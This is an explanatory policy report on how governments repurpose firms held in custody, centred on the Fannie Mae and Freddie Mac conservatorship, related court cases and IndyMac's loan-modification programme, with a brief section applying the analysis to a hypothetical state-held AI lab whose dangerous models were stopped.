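# How governments use seized firms for policy goals, and what that implies for a frozen AI lab

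## What is state custody of a firm, and when is a firm repurposed?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy home loans from banks and other lenders and guarantee them for investors. On 7 September 2008, as house prices fell and losses on those guarantees mounted, their federal regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took control of both companies to keep them solvent. *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart at News Conference Announcing Conservatorship* (2008) gives the agency's objective as "returning the entities to normal business operations".

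The government still controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 8 January 2026, when President Donald Trump instructed his "Representatives" in a social media post to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds. Trump presented the move as a way to lower housing costs ahead of the November midterm elections (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Tells Fannie, Freddie to Buy $200 Billion of Mortgage Debt*, 2026). FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would do the buying (Semafor, *Fannie, Freddie to buy US mortgage bonds, agency chief says*, 2026). A push to end government control has since failed (Pascus, *How the push to privatization fell apart*, 2026).

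A government repurposes a firm when it holds the firm in custody and uses it for a public goal other than the one that justified taking it. The term is neutral, since repurposing can be lawful and can even leave the firm better off. Mortgage companies are the best-documented case, but the same issue could arise with an AI developer. A government might hold a developer whose models it had stopped because they were dangerous, and someone might then propose a good use for the models.

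### Custody, ownership and regulation

A custodian is any official or body that runs a firm on the authority of the state or a court, in place of its owners. US law divides this role between a conservator, who keeps a troubled firm operating and preserves its assets, and a receiver, who winds up a failed firm and pays its creditors. When FHFA became conservator of the two mortgage companies, its *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008) said that business would "continue without interruption" and that a company in conservatorship "is not liquidated". If FHFA had been their receiver, the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* would have required it to put the companies into liquidation and turn their assets into money, by sale or by transfer to a successor.

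Custody differs from ownership. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept their shares in 2008 and could still trade them, but they lost their votes and dividends. In *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*, written for Congress a week after the event, Jickling (2008) judged "seizure" and "takeover" to be accurate words for it because FHFA had full control of operations. The Treasury, which put up the rescue money, received warrants, which are options, to buy up to 79.9% of each company's common stock for $0.00001 a share. The state thus held a claim on majority ownership without exercising it. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2020) still described both as private companies whose employees do not work for the government. A state can therefore direct a firm completely without buying it, and part of the gain or loss from its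 decisions falls on shareholders who have no say.

Custody is harder to tell apart from ordinary regulation, since FHFA does both. A regulator sets limits, and the firm's managers decide what to do within them. In February 2008, seven months before the takeover, the regulator removed the caps on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's investment portfolios, but, as Lockhart recounted, the companies lacked the capital to expand them. A conservator can order a firm to grow, because it holds the powers of management, boards and shareholders together, as FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships* sets out. *From $40 billion to $225 billion* (Slodysko, 2026) describes a January 2026 email in which FHFA acted in both roles. It raised the limit on each company's bond holdings and instructed the companies to make purchases that needed the higher limit, so as to "exert meaningful downward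 pressure" on mortgage rates.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac make money, and what they risk

The core business takes four steps.

1. A bank lends a household, say, $300,000 for thirty years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot make the loan themselves, because the law confines them to buying loans that others have made.
2. The bank sells the loan to one of the two companies. Small lenders mostly take cash. Large ones tend to hand over a whole pool of loans and receive a mortgage-backed security in exchange, which is a bond that pays out from the pool. (The "mortgage bonds" of Trump's order are these securities.) When a company has paid cash, it does the pooling itself and sells the security to investors.
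3. The company guarantees the security. Investors receive the households' payments, less fees, and if a household stops paying, the company buys the loan out of the pool at its full unpaid balance. To the investor this looks like an early repayment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2026) explains. Any loss on the house belongs to the company.
4. In return the company collects a guarantee fee, which the household pays as part of its interest rate or in upfront charges that the lender passes on. The average on loans acquired in 2024 was 0.65% of the loan amount a year, according to FHFA's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Single-Family Guarantee Fees in 2024* (2025). On the $300,000 loan that comes to about $1,950 in the first year.

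Alongside the guarantees, each company runs an investment portfolio. It borrows money, buys mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, and keeps the difference between what they pay and what the borrowing costs. In mid-2008 the two portfolios together held $1.5 trillion of mortgage assets. The main risk is a rise in short-term interest rates, because the company has to keep renewing its borrowing while the mortgages still pay the old rate. The 2026 bond purchases are part of this portfolio business. A company that buys a security it has already guaranteed takes on no new default risk, but it takes on interest-rate risk that an outside investor would otherwise have carried.

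FHFA inherited so much trouble on its first day because of the guarantees. A guarantee lasts as long as the loan, so the companies were still liable for mortgages they had bought years earlier, when lending standards were looser. Lockhart (2008), in *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, told Congress that about a third of their new business in the first half of 2007 was loans with thin documentation, interest-only payments or several risky features at once, compared with 14% in 2005. On 30 September 2008, three weeks into custody, FHFA counted 30.7 million mortgages on the two companies' books. Of these, 2.21%, or roughly 680,000, were at least 60 days late, up from 1.46% at the end of March.

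FHFA could not avoid these losses by doing nothing. Every foreclosure would cost the companies money, so easing a struggling borrower's terms might cost them less than leaving the loan alone. A conservator can defend such help as preserving assets, even when the government also wants to help the borrower. Taking on new risk is harder to defend this way, because the firm could have declined it.

### Three questions and five forms

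To tell repurposing from ordinary custody, it helps to ask whether the firm's activity changed, who gained, and who lost. The answers then need to be compared with the reason for the seizure.

In September 2008, FHFA stopped Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from paying dividends. The companies kept over $2 billion a year in capital that would have gone to shareholders, and they went on buying and guaranteeing loans as before. FHFA had taken custody of them because they lacked capital, so stopping the dividends served the purpose of the custody.

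A levy on guarantee fees gives a different result. In December 2011 Congress extended a payroll tax cut and, in the same law, required the companies to raise their fees by 0.1 percentage points and send the money to the Treasury. The activity again stayed the same, but the levy raised money for the federal budget without strengthening the companies' own finances. Mortgage borrowers paid for it, about $300 in the first year on the loan in the example above. Congress extended the levy in 2021, and it now runs until 2032. Checking only whether the firm was doing anything new would miss this case, though it is not a pure one, since Congress could have imposed the same charge on companies outside custody.

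Whether a firm has been repurposed depends on why the state seized it, which can be hard to settle. In his September 2008 testimony, Lockhart said one goal of the conservatorships was to "make more mortgages available at a lower cost for the American people". The 2026 bond order fits that goal, but so would almost any use of a mortgage company, and nothing would then count as repurposing. A more useful baseline is the narrower goal of making the failing companies sound and keeping them running. By that baseline, the bond order counts as repurposing, because it expanded the companies' activity in the hope of making mortgages cheaper for house buyers, and put the added risk on the companies and the Treasury behind them. As Semafor pointed out, the companies may also profit from the bonds, so a gain to the firm does not rule out repurposing.

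Repurposing takes five forms, and one order can combine several of them.

*Expanding an activity.* The custodian has the firm do more of something it already does. The bond purchases are the plain example.

*Changing the terms.* The firm serves the same customers on different terms, such as a lower rate or a longer time to repay. This form is the most likely to be ambiguous. Lockhart promised Congress in 2008 that loan modification would be a high priority "both as a matter of good business" and as support for the companies' mission. Whether that was repurposing depends on how much the modifications saved the companies compared with foreclosure, which varies from loan to loan.

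*Taking the revenue.* The firm operates as before, but the state redirects its earnings. The fee levy did this on a small scale. The Treasury did it on a large scale from August 2012, by replacing a fixed 10% dividend on its rescue money with a claim on all of the companies' net worth above a small buffer.

*Using the firm's data.* A custodian acquires the firm's records and can use them for purposes unrelated to the business. The evidence here consists of allegations. Pulte referred several public officials to the Justice Department for mortgage fraud, including a Federal Reserve governor and New York's attorney general. The Real Deal's *Congressional watchdog investigating Bill Pulte* (2025) reports complaints inside Fannie Mae that senior officials had improperly asked workers to open the mortgage documents in question. Pulte had spoken only of a "tip". The Government Accountability Office,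 which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed to investigate whether Pulte misused his office by releasing such records, according to National Mortgage News's *GAO to investigate FHFA's Pulte over mortgage fraud claims*. If the complaints are accurate, documents that borrowers had supplied to get a loan were used for criminal referrals.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are only a mild example of restarting a stopped activity, because FHFA kept nearly all of their business going. A 2008 law required them to pay a small share of their new business into funds for affordable housing. FHFA suspended those payments that year, while the companies were losing money, and restarted the payments in 2015, when both were still in custody. Low-income renters stood to gain, while the companies gave up cash that could have gone towards their own recovery or to the Treasury. These payments were not dangerous,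 and a restart matters far more when an activity was stopped because it was dangerous.

### What a frozen AI lab would consist of

In this report, a frozen AI lab is a hypothetical AI developer in state custody whose training and models the state has stopped because of danger. Four parts of the lab would matter to a custodian.

The lab's most important asset is its model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are computer files, so locking up one copy does not secure the others. The computing power comes from specialised chips in data centres, which another company may own and lease to the lab. In that case, the custodian controls the lease but not the machines. The staff know how to run the models and train better ones, but they can resign. Customers, possibly including government agencies, may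 have built the models into their own products and work.

A custodian could freeze an AI lab, because a stopped model does nothing until someone runs it. Nobody could have switched off Fannie Mae in September 2008, because thirty million mortgages would have gone on producing payments and defaults whatever the custodian did. But neither of the usual custodial roles amounts to a freeze. A conservator would ordinarily keep the service running and a receiver would look for a buyer for the weights, so the custodian of a frozen lab would need instructions to do neither.

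A restart is any renewed use of what the state had stopped, and for an AI lab it could take four forms:

- *Internal use.* The lab's own staff run the model again, for research or to write code. This is the hardest kind to police, because a custodian who wants to find out whether a model is still dangerous has to run it, and a test can turn into routine use by small steps.
- *Use by selected agencies.* A few public bodies, for instance those that defend government networks, get access that everyone else lacks.
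- *Public service.* Ordinary customers can use the model again, perhaps with new restrictions.
- *New training.* The lab trains the stopped model further or builds a successor. The other kinds of restart bring back a model whose behaviour somebody has already examined, at least in part. New training produces one that nobody has.

The three questions apply to each of these, except that the reason for the seizure is danger rather than insolvency. An agency that regains access to a model benefits from it directly. If the original judgement of danger was right, the harm may fall on people who are neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders and who may not know the model is running.

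## What allows and encourages a custodian to pursue public goals?

FHFA's powers as conservator come from the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 (the Recovery Act), which became law on 30 July 2008, less than six weeks before the agency took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Under the U.S. Code, a conservator takes over the powers of managers, boards and shareholders. It may take action "necessary to put the regulated entity in a sound and solvent condition". It may also do what is appropriate to carry on the company's business and to "preserve and conserve" its "assets and property".

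The law says a conservator "may" act to make a company sound and conserve what it owns, but does not require it to, whereas a receiver "shall" liquidate the company. FHFA's inspector general, FHFA-OIG (2012), accordingly described the conservator's powers as "discretionary or permissive" and distinguished them from the duties that Congress gave FHFA as a regulator. The director has wide discretion as conservator, but as regulator must see that the companies operate safely, that their activities support a liquid and resilient housing finance market, and that those activities are consistent with the public interest.

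A further clause widens the conservator's discretion by letting it take any action the section authorises that FHFA determines to be "in the best interests of the regulated entity or the Agency". The last three words are unusual because they let the conservator count its own interests. A guardian who managed a child's money for the guardian's own benefit would ordinarily be in breach of duty.

The Act also protects the conservator from interference by courts and other agencies. Courts may not "restrain or affect" the conservator's use of its powers. A company can ask a court to remove the conservator only within 30 days of the appointment, and in 2008 both boards had consented to the appointment. No other federal or state agency may direct or supervise FHFA in this role.

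Formally, then, the Treasury cannot give FHFA orders. It gained influence by contract instead. In return for the rescue money, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac agreed to get the Treasury's approval before issuing shares, paying dividends or leaving conservatorship, among other things. These vetoes let the Treasury block a plan but not impose a new programme.

### Collins v. Yellen

Shareholders tested the limits of the best-interests clause by suing over the 2012 agreement that sent nearly all of the companies' net worth to the Treasury. They argued that FHFA had exceeded its authority as conservator. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that claim in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021).

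Because courts cannot interfere with what FHFA does as conservator, the shareholders could win only by showing that the agreement fell outside a conservator's powers. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, noted that those powers include acting in the agency's own interests. FHFA is a public body, so he took its interests to include those of the public it serves. A conservator may therefore "aim to rehabilitate" a company in a way that benefits the public, even if another way would be better for the company.

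Alito then applied this to the 2012 agreement. The companies had repeatedly drawn rescue money from the Treasury to pay the Treasury's own fixed dividend, and this practice threatened to use up the money. He wrote that FHFA "could have reasonably concluded" that ending it would serve people who rely on a stable mortgage market.

The shareholders had three objections:

- *The companies were about to become profitable.* If they had kept their earnings, they could have built up a cushion against losses and would have needed less rescue money. Alito replied that this strategy rested on speculative projections and that FHFA could prefer a more certain one.
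- *The companies could have paid the dividend in kind*, by increasing the Treasury's claim on them instead of handing over cash. Alito thought this would only postpone the cash obligation.
- *Taking all their capital amounted to liquidation*, which only a receiver may carry out. Alito answered that the companies had gone on operating at full steam.

The Court's reply about profits gives a custodian the most room. It asked only whether a reasonable agency could have made FHFA's choice, given what FHFA knew. Few public programmes with a plausible link to housing would fail that test. The ruling has limits, since Alito still spoke of rehabilitating the companies and relied on evidence that they were in business. A conservator who ruined them, or used them for something unrelated to mortgages, would have a weaker defence. The 2026 bond purchases probably fall well inside those limits.

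### Who can dismiss the conservator

*Collins* also gave the president more control over the conservator. Congress had made FHFA an independent agency with a single director whom the president could remove only "for cause". The Court held that this restriction violated the separation of powers, as it had held a year earlier for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

A lawyer whom the Court had appointed to defend the restriction argued that a conservator takes the place of a private company and so does not wield executive power. The majority disagreed because FHFA must carry out a federal statute even as conservator, and may use powers that "differ critically" from those of most conservators. The broad powers that allowed FHFA to serve the public thus became one reason to place it under the president. President Joe Biden dismissed the director, Mark Calabria, on the day of the ruling.

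No other agency can give the conservator orders, but its independence is limited because the president can dismiss its director for refusing an order.

Congress might once have got around this by putting a commission in charge, because a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, let it protect members of multi-member agencies from dismissal. But in March 2025, Trump removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission. His only stated reason was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026). One of them sued, and the Supreme Court ended the protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

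In a companion case, the justices voted 5–4 to keep for-cause removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. Chief Justice John Roberts tied that exception to the founders' belief that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). An official who runs a seized company would find it hard to claim the same exception.

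### Whom does a conservator conserve for?

Calabria had helped to draft the conservatorship provisions as a Senate staff member, and he read them much more narrowly than the Court later did. Writing for the Cato Institute before he became director, he argued that a conservator must "conserve" the company and must not let the government use it "as a slush fund". He wrote that the drafters meant to "nurse those companies back to health". He found nothing in the conservator's powers about relief for "underwater" borrowers, who owe more than their homes are worth. He also rejected the idea that FHFA's broad public mission authorized such relief, because he thought a general statement of purpose could not replace the operative provisions.

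Calabria was answering the journalist Matt Yglesias, who thought Congress could not have created the conservatorships merely to minimise taxpayers' direct losses. Calabria's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "conservator" and the clause he quoted. But he did not discuss the best-interests clause, which the Supreme Court later relied on. A drafter's recollection of what he meant also matters little compared with the words Congress enacted.

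Calabria's view of what the law requires lost in 2021, but a conservator can still adopt it as policy, because a conservator that "may" use a power may also choose not to. FHFA took a narrow view in its early years. In 2009 it called preserving the companies' assets its "top goal", and it later told Congress and the public that this meant minimising losses on behalf of taxpayers.

That position differs from both Calabria's and the Court's. A conservator who protects the Treasury's money will turn down costly help for borrowers, as Calabria wanted, but may still take the company's profits. So a new director can change the purpose of a conservatorship even if the law stays the same.

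### What the shareholders won

The shareholders did better with a contract claim. They relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which bars a party with discretion under a contract from using it arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other side of what it could reasonably expect. FindLaw's *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* reproduces the appeal court's account of the case.

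The first trial, in 2022, ended with a hung jury. In 2023 a second jury found that FHFA had broken the covenant. The jurors heard that the 2012 agreement was "unprecedented". They also heard that, two weeks before announcing it, FHFA and the Treasury received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the dividend they owed. The agencies responded with a "renewed push" to complete the agreement.

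The jury awarded the shareholders $612.4 million. They had put their loss at about $1.6 billion, the one-day fall in the value of their shares when FHFA announced the agreement. Interest brought the judgment to $812 million, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 24 July 2026. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) reports that the court refused a group of shareholders a further $48 billion in restitution, which would have interfered with FHFA's authority as conservator.

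The *Fairholme* verdict is compatible with *Collins*. *Collins* concerned whether FHFA had the power to make the agreement, while the *Fairholme* jury decided whether shareholders could reasonably have expected FHFA to use that power as it did. A conservator can therefore act within its powers and still owe damages.

That probably does little to restrain a custodian. The $812 million is about half of one per cent of the extra $151.2 billion that the companies had paid the Treasury under the agreement by the end of 2022, and no FHFA official has to pay any of it. The appeal judges also noted that damages would not stop FHFA from doing the same thing again. If it sold new shares and then took the profits a second time, the buyers could not call the move unprecedented. In its annual report for 2025, Fannie Mae already warns investors that FHFA may require it to take actions that reduce its profits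 or expose it to more risk. Such warnings would make a future claim of surprise harder to win.

Shareholders who argued that the government had taken their property without compensation got nothing. An appeals court held that they had no property interest to claim for, because Congress had allowed FHFA to put public interests ahead of theirs (Orrick 2025).

### The duty to help homeowners

The Recovery Act permits a conservator to pursue public goals. A second law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, requires FHFA to pursue one of them. Bush signed this second law on 3 October 2008, less than four weeks after the takeover. Its Section 110 covers "federal property managers", meaning public bodies that hold or control mortgages, including FHFA as conservator.

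Each manager must carry out a plan to maximise assistance for homeowners. The manager must also encourage mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments and deal with missed ones, to use federal programmes that reduce foreclosures. According to FHFA's *Conservatorship*, each manager must also report to Congress every 30 days on the number and types of loan modifications and the number of foreclosures. FHFA sent its first report on 2 December 2008.

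Section 110 qualifies this duty by requiring managers to consider net present value, which means comparing what a modified loan is worth today with what a foreclosure would bring. Suppose foreclosing on a house would recover $150,000, while modifying the loan would make it worth $170,000, allowing for the chance that the borrower defaults again. Modification would help the household and save $20,000, so the duty to help and the power to conserve assets both support modifying the loan.

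Now suppose that the modified loan would be worth only $140,000, so helping the household would cost $10,000. Section 110 requires FHFA to consider that cost but does not specify how much is acceptable. It allows managers to reduce principal but does not require them to, so FHFA's acting director could later refuse principal forgiveness without clearly breaking the law.

Section 110 therefore gives FHFA a strong legal basis for easing the terms of existing loans, but little for the 2026 bond purchases, which were meant to make new mortgages cheaper. For those purchases, FHFA has to rely on the broader discretion in the Recovery Act.

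### An earlier custodian with fixed duties

Congress had been more specific in 1989, when it created the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations, lenders that specialised in home mortgages. The corporation took over failed associations, and its main task was to sell their assets. Its statute, the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, required it to get the best return it could, limit the damage to local property markets, and preserve affordable housing for people on low and moderate incomes.

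Congress turned the housing duty into rules for selling property. For about three months the corporation could offer eligible cheaper houses only to a restricted group, mainly households earning no more than 115% of the local median income, but also non-profit and public bodies. Buyers of eligible apartment buildings had to reserve at least 35% of the flats for lower-income tenants. The corporation sold more than 100,000 houses and flats under this programme.

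These sales were also a form of repurposing, because the preference for poorer households could lower the price the corporation received. But the rules set out in advance which properties the programme covered and who could benefit. An official who wanted to go further would have had to ask Congress to change them. The Recovery Act contains no such list of properties or beneficiaries for a conservator.

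The 1989 Act also required the corporation to close by 31 December 1996. Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 1995, and the corporation closed then. The Recovery Act puts no time limit on a conservatorship, and by March 2012 FHFA-OIG saw "no end in sight" for the two it was reviewing.

The comparison makes the earlier law look somewhat better than it should. An end date suits a body that is selling off a stock of assets, because each sale leaves it with less work. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy new mortgages every day, so their conservator always has new work.

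### When does a politician use a firm?

Legal discretion doesn't explain why a government would use a firm in custody when it could pay for a programme from its own budget. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed an answer for state-controlled firms in *Politicians and Firms* (1994). In their model, a politician wants a firm to employ more people than it needs, because the extra workers will be grateful. The firm's manager and private shareholders want profits, so the two sides bargain, using treasury subsidies and, where they can get away with it, bribes.

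A simplified version without bribes shows what control is worth. It needs four quantities:

- L is what the politician's project costs the firm.
- B is the politician's own gain from the project, in money terms.
- a is the share of the firm's profits that belongs to private shareholders. The treasury gets the rest.
- k is how much the politician minds each dollar the treasury loses. It lies between 0 and 1, because the loss is spread across many taxpayers who barely notice it.

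If the shareholders control the firm, they will refuse the project unless the government pays its full cost. The treasury then loses L, and the politician goes ahead only if

B > kL.

If the politician controls the firm, he can simply order the project. Private shareholders lose aL and the treasury loses (1 − a)L. He does not have to compensate the shareholders, so he goes ahead if

B > k(1 − a)L.

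Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to the politician, who feels 40 cents of every dollar the treasury loses. Private shareholders own half of the firm. If he doesn't control the firm, the treasury has to cover the full cost, which he feels as a $40 million loss, so he drops the project. If he does control it, the shareholders bear half of the same $100 million cost, the loss he feels falls to $20 million, and he goes ahead.

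Because B measures what the politician gains, the inequality does not show whether the project is good for the public, to whom it might be worth $200 million or nothing. The model predicts that control leads to more projects, both valuable and worthless, including some that the politician would not have asked the treasury to fund openly.

Shleifer and Vishny find that when bribes are possible, who controls the firm matters much less, because the manager and the politician can bargain to the same outcome whichever of them starts with control. Custody makes such bargaining difficult, since the conservator has taken over the powers of the managers and shareholders who might have bargained. Custody therefore more closely resembles the version of the model in which the politician gives the orders.

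The model still fits Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac imperfectly. Since 2012 the Treasury has had a claim on nearly all of their profits, so a is close to zero and private shareholders have little left to take. Under the model, control should therefore save the politician almost nothing.

The saving is more likely to be in k. A subsidy usually needs a vote in Congress and appears in the budget as spending, while a seized company can give up profit without a vote, and the loss may not show up for years. Trump could order the 2026 bond purchases without asking Congress for money, and if the bonds lose value, the loss will appear in the companies' accounts, possibly under another president.

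The custodian must separately decide whether to comply with a request, a choice Shleifer and Vishny did not model. Suppose refusing carries a probability p of dismissal, the job is worth J to the director, and complying would do harm H to the director's reputation or conscience. A director who considers only these things complies when pJ > H. *Collins* raised p by allowing dismissal without cause. The *Fairholme* damages do little to raise H, because someone else pays them. Section 110 probably lowers H for requests to help homeowners, since the director can point to a legal duty.

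### Evidence from state-owned banks

Economists have measured political influence most carefully in government-owned banks. In *The Effects of Government Ownership on Bank Lending* (2004), Paola Sapienza used records of individual loans to Italian companies in the 1990s. She compared the interest rates that state-owned and private banks charged similar companies, including companies that borrowed from both. Comparing only average rates would be misleading, because the two kinds of bank may lend to different kinds of company.

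State-owned banks charged about 0.44 percentage points less interest than private banks, which saved a company $4,400 a year on a $1 million loan. The lower rates could reflect a wish to serve the public, and the banks did favour companies in depressed areas. But they also favoured large companies, which fits that explanation less well. Political parties had ties to particular banks through the appointment of the banks' heads. The stronger a bank's party was in the area where a company borrowed, the lower the rate the bank charged there, which regional need alone would not easily explain.

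In *Politicians and Banks* (2005), Serdar Dinç compared the growth of lending at large government-owned and private banks in many countries, in election years and in other years. The private banks serve as a check because an economic boom or a general rise in demand for credit should affect them too. In emerging markets, government-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks, by about 11% of their loan portfolios. The result held after Dinç controlled for differences between countries and between individual banks.

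Together the two studies are strong evidence that politicians influence the lenders they control, but weaker evidence of how large that influence would be in custody. An Italian bank manager could offer a favoured company a better rate, whereas Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy loans in bulk under common standards, so favours to individual borrowers are harder to arrange. Dinç's result comes from countries where courts and legislatures may restrain politicians less than in the United States. Custody also usually begins in a crisis, when there can be good reasons to lend more that are unrelated to an election.

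Other differences suggest that custody could be more tempting than outright ownership. A custodian may be able to leave part of a bank's losses with private shareholders, whereas a government that owns the bank outright bears them all. A government that buys in bulk can also still choose when to buy. Trump's bond order came ten months before the midterm elections, which is consistent with Dinç's findings, though a single order is weak evidence of a pattern.

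## How did custodians use seized lenders to modify mortgages?

IndyMac, a California mortgage bank, failed on 11 July 2008, eight weeks before FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and handles failed banks, became receiver of the old bank. It moved nearly all the assets into a new bank, IndyMac Federal Bank, which it ran as conservator until it could find a buyer. The FDIC stopped IndyMac from making new mortgages but still had to deal with more than 60,000 borrowers who were behind on old ones.

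FDIC chairman Sheila Bair had argued since at least October 2007 that lenders should modify such loans instead of foreclosing. She could only urge private lenders to do this, but at IndyMac her own agency ran the lender. On 20 August 2008 the FDIC announced a modification programme there, which Bair called "win-win". Creditors would recover more than from foreclosure, and borrowers would keep their homes.

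Bair had little legal room to help borrowers at the creditors' expense. John Bovenzi, who ran IndyMac for the FDIC, explained in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020) that the agency must maximise the value of a failed bank's assets and so cannot give out subsidies. IndyMac owned only 7% of the 653,000 mortgages it serviced and collected payments on the rest for other investors. Krimminger told Congress in *The Private Sector and Government Response to the Mortgage Foreclosure Crisis* (2009) that a servicer could modify an investor's troubled loan if doing so would bring in more than foreclosing. The programme was therefore proper only if each modification was "win-win".

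### How the IndyMac programme worked

In November 2008 the FDIC published its four-step method as "Mod in a Box", a guide for other lenders.

1. *Find eligible loans.* The borrower had to live in the house and be at least 60 days late. (The guide also allowed loans on which default was foreseeable, but IndyMac's contracts ruled this out for loans in securities.) Borrowers in bankruptcy or about to lose the house at a foreclosure sale did not qualify. About 40,000 of IndyMac's troubled loans were potentially eligible.
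2. *Set a target payment.* Housing costs, meaning the mortgage payment plus property tax, insurance and any association dues, should take no more than 38% of gross income. If that target cut the payment by less than 10%, the servicer tried 35% and then 31%. In early 2009 the FDIC moved to 31% for all new modifications.
3. *Change the loan until it meets the target.* The servicer added the missed interest and costs to the balance and then cut the interest rate, to as little as 3%. The lower rate lasted five years and then rose by up to one percentage point a year, stopping at the market rate on the day of the offer. If the rate cut was not enough, the servicer spread the payments over 40 years from the loan's original start. As a last resort it deferred part of the principal, which then carried no interest and fell due when the borrower paid off the loan.
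4. *Apply the net present value test.* The servicer made the offer only if the modified loan was worth more today than foreclosure would bring.

Borrowers in arrears tend not to open letters from their bank, so IndyMac sent its offers by FedEx, with the new monthly payment printed on them. It also paid housing charities up to $500 for each borrower they counselled who completed a modification. By late November 2008 IndyMac had mailed 23,000 offers and completed more than 5,300 modifications, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC Offers Loan Mod Kit to Servicers*. The average monthly payment fell by $380, or 23%.

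### The test applied to one loan

Suppose a household earns $5,500 a month before tax. It owes $300,000, including arrears, at 7.5% interest with thirty years left, and its house is now worth $240,000. The mortgage payment is $2,098 a month, and property tax and insurance add $400, so housing takes 45% of income.

At the 31% target, the household can spend $1,705 a month on housing, which leaves $1,305 for the mortgage. Cutting the interest rate to 3.25% lowers the payment to that amount without extending the term or deferring principal. A household earning $5,000 a month would also have needed a longer term. The rate starts to rise after five years and reaches the market rate in the ninth year, when the payment is about $1,790.

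The FDIC's method converts future payments into today's money at the market mortgage rate, which the FDIC put at about 6.5% when the programme began. At that rate, the modified payments are worth about $254,000 even if the household makes all of them, so the modification costs the lender at least about $46,000.

Foreclosure costs more. Take off 10% of the house's value for further price falls, 10% for the poor prices that foreclosed houses fetch and 10% for selling costs, and $168,000 is left. Unpaid interest, taxes and legal fees might take another $18,000, so the lender recovers $150,000. A few borrowers would catch up without any help, however. If one in ten does, and repays in full, leaving the loan alone is worth

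0.10 × $300,000 + 0.90 × $150,000 = $165,000.

The modification may also fail. A household that defaults again, or redefaults, still loses its house, and the lender has meanwhile gone months without full payment. The FDIC's formula charges a redefault with nine more months of interest, tax and insurance, plus any further fall in the house's price. If those come to $20,000, the lender recovers $130,000. With a 40% redefault rate, the modification is worth

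0.60 × $254,000 + 0.40 × $130,000 = $204,400.

The loan passes the test by $39,400. Modification stops paying when the redefault rate reaches

($254,000 − $165,000) ÷ ($254,000 − $130,000) = 72%.

A lender could therefore expect most of its modifications to fail and still do better by offering them. But changing the other assumptions one at a time shows that the break-even rate depends heavily on them.

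| Assumption changed | Value of leaving the loan alone | Value of modifying, at 40% redefault | Break-even redefault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $165,000 | $204,400 | 72% |
| 40% of borrowers catch up unaided, instead of 10% | $210,000 | $204,400 | 35% |
| Payments discounted at 9%, instead of 6.5% | $165,000 | $169,000 | 46% |

The second row concerns borrowers who would have paid anyway. Modifying their loans gives up money the lender would have collected, and if there are enough of them, the programme loses money even when most modified loans perform well. The third row matters because 6.5% was the going rate for sound borrowers, and someone who has just missed several payments is riskier. An investor who wanted a higher return for that risk would value the modified payments at much less.

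*The Net Present Value Test in Foreclosure Fairness Act Mediation* (2015), training material from the Washington State Department of Commerce, warns that the test's answer is "only as good as the inputs". The FDIC's guide told servicers to check their assumptions against experience and update them regularly. That helps, but a custodian who wants more modifications can still get more loans to pass the test by choosing a lower discount rate or forecasting lower house prices.

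### What happened to IndyMac's borrowers

By 31 May 2009 IndyMac had nearly 17,400 modifications, and 15.6% of the borrowers had redefaulted. National Mortgage News compared this with a 27% redefault rate, measured at the end of March, for most modifications that the wider industry had completed in the last quarter of 2008. The two figures cover different mixes of loans, but payment cuts are a plausible reason for the gap. Almost all of IndyMac's modifications cut the payment by more than 10%, compared with only 37% of the industry's. Some of the industry's modifications raised the payment, because they added arrears to the balance without lowering the interest rate enough.

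The 15.6% had risen to 22.0% by 31 August, according to figures reproduced in the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Loan Modification Program* (2010), and to 25% by the end of September.

A programme's early redefault rate understates how often its modifications fail, because borrowers count as redefaulters only after falling 60 days behind. Someone whose loan was modified last month cannot yet be one, so recent modifications hold the rate down while a programme is growing. Between the end of May and the end of August, IndyMac's completed modifications rose by 27%, to 22,062, but redefaults rose by nearly 80%, from about 2,700 to 4,846. If all the new redefaults came from loans modified before June, about 28% of those loans had redefaulted by the end of August. Even that is an early count, because the interest rates on the modified loans had not begun to rise.

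Krimminger said the oldest modifications might also do worse than later ones because many of those borrowers had been behind for months before IndyMac reached them, and the longer someone has been behind, the harder it is to recover. He also reported that the monthly rate of new redefaults had fallen after the FDIC lowered its target from 38% to 31% of income.

The August figures fit the idea that deeper relief lasts longer. Among borrowers who got only a rate cut, 29% had redefaulted, compared with 17% of those who also got a longer term and 9% of those who had principal deferred as well. But the lower income target made deferral necessary more often, so the deepest modifications were probably newer on average and borrowers had had less time to redefault.

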